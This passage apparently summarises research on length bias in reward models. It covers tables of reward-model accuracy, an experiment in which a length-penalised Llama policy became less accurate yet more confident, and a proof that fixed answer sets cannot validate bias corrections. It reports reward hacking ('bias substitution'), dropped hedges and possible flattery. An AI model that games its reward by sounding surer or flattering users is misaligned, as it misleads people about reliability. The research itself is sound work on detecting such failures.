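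| Reward model | Picks short correct solution | Picks long correct solution | Short, after removing length direction | Long, after removing length direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

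The old DeBERTa model clearly rewarded length rather than correctness. It picked the long correct solution 83.7% of the time, but it couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Without the length direction, it did no better than guessing on either task.

The four newer models have the opposite problem. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wrong solution in 19% of pairs when the correct one was short and in 44% when it was long. The long solutions were deliberately padded, so a reader might well prefer the short ones, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is worse than a wordy right one. Some of the long versions may also contain new mistakes, since a fairly small model wrote them. Those mistakes can't be the main reason three of the four models lost accuracy, because removing the length direction recovered most of it.

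In these four models, the correction made the reward penalize long answers less and barely changed accuracy on short ones. Taking length out of a reward doesn't always shorten answers.

Taking length out of the reward lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The team also used the corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. The share of correct picks on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose for four of the five models.

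A reward model can have both problems at once. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding in mathematics, but when Li and colleagues used it for standard training, chat answers doubled in length. A single description such as "this reward model favours length", or a single correction, may therefore be wrong for some kinds of prompt.

### Shorter, surer and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues found a more serious drawback. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, again using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. They then tested the models on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. They also asked the models how confident they were.

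| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

MMLU accuracy didn't change. The penalised model could evidently still pick correct answers from a list, but it produced fewer of them on its own. As its own answers became less accurate, it grew more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain these changes.

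The team calls this bias substitution. After the reward for one feature is removed, the policy is still trained to raise its score, so it shifts to other features that the reward model scores highly. Confidence is a likely candidate because Fein and colleagues found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 27 percentage points. A length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop the hedge, because the hedge adds tokens.

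A hedge can make an answer longer without padding it. Seven words that tell the reader to check an answer can be more useful than the rest of the sentence, but a length penalty lowers the reward for them as much as it would for seven words of repetition.

Disagreeing with the user may be another example. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. If it takes more words to tell people they were wrong, a length penalty could encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user.

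It is hard to say how far the loss on TriviaQA generalises, because the model was small and the penalty was a plain deduction, which Li and colleagues criticise for rewarding brevity at any level of quality. At 8 points per 100 tokens, an answer of 170 tokens loses 13.6 points. The lost words may have helped the model reach correct answers, or the deduction may have been so large that it kept the model from learning anything else from the reward model. Repeating the experiment with a rescaled reward would help distinguish these explanations. Conversely, Li and colleagues tested their chat models on benchmarks that don't measure stated confidence, so a similar shift in those models' confidence could have gone unnoticed.

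### Why a fixed set of answers can't approve a correction

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They check that its scores no longer follow length and that it still picks the better answer about as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can tell whether the correction will help. They distinguish four main outcomes, according to what happens when a policy trains on the corrected reward instead of the original one:

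| | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get better | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Answers get worse | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

The proof uses four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the model at the start of training. The starting model doesn't affect any score computed from the test answers, so every such score is identical in all four cases. Yet each case leads to a different outcome in the table. The result holds even if the researchers know the true quality of every test answer.

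A simplified, invented example shows how the starting model can matter so much. There are three kinds of answer: long and careful (worth 6 to the reader), short and careful (worth 8), and short and overconfident (worth 2). The original reward model gives them 3, 1 and 2 points. The correction removes a bonus of 2 points for length, which leaves 1, 1 and 2. Model A starts out giving these answers 30%, 68% and 2% of the time, and Model B gives them 30%, 35% and 35% of the time. The formula for the best policy, with a penalty weight of 1, then gives these results:

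| Starting model | Overconfident answers, original reward | Overconfident answers, corrected reward | Average value, original reward | Average value, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| B | 27% | 59% | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Removing the length bonus helps Model A and harms Model B. Model A mostly switches to short, careful answers, which it already wrote often. Model B already wrote many overconfident answers, which the reward model scores highest. The three kinds of answer get the same scores for both models, so the scores alone could not have revealed this difference.

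The theorem shows that a fixed test can't rule out harm, and the authors chose their four cases to illustrate this, so neither shows how often harm occurs. They also found the problem in practice when they tested an earlier correction, which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers to mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

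As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or using that reward for best-of-n selection, and comparing the answers with those produced under the original reward. Researchers should measure correctness and at least length, confidence and flattery, using two or more starting models from different families. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to tell the four outcomes apart.

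That guarantee covers only the features that the researchers measured, so a policy could still have shifted to one they didn't measure. It also requires knowing whether the answers got better. Researchers can check this with an answer key for trivia and mathematics, but people disagree about which answers to an open-ended question are better.

The team then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none had enough evidence to show that its correction worked. In five, answers got worse in at least one setting. One of these five, which removes a length direction, has the same two lead authors as the review. It still improved answers with four of the five reward models in their new tests. Twelve other works tested a trained policy or selected answers and reported an improvement, but they didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining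 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, which changed in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment.
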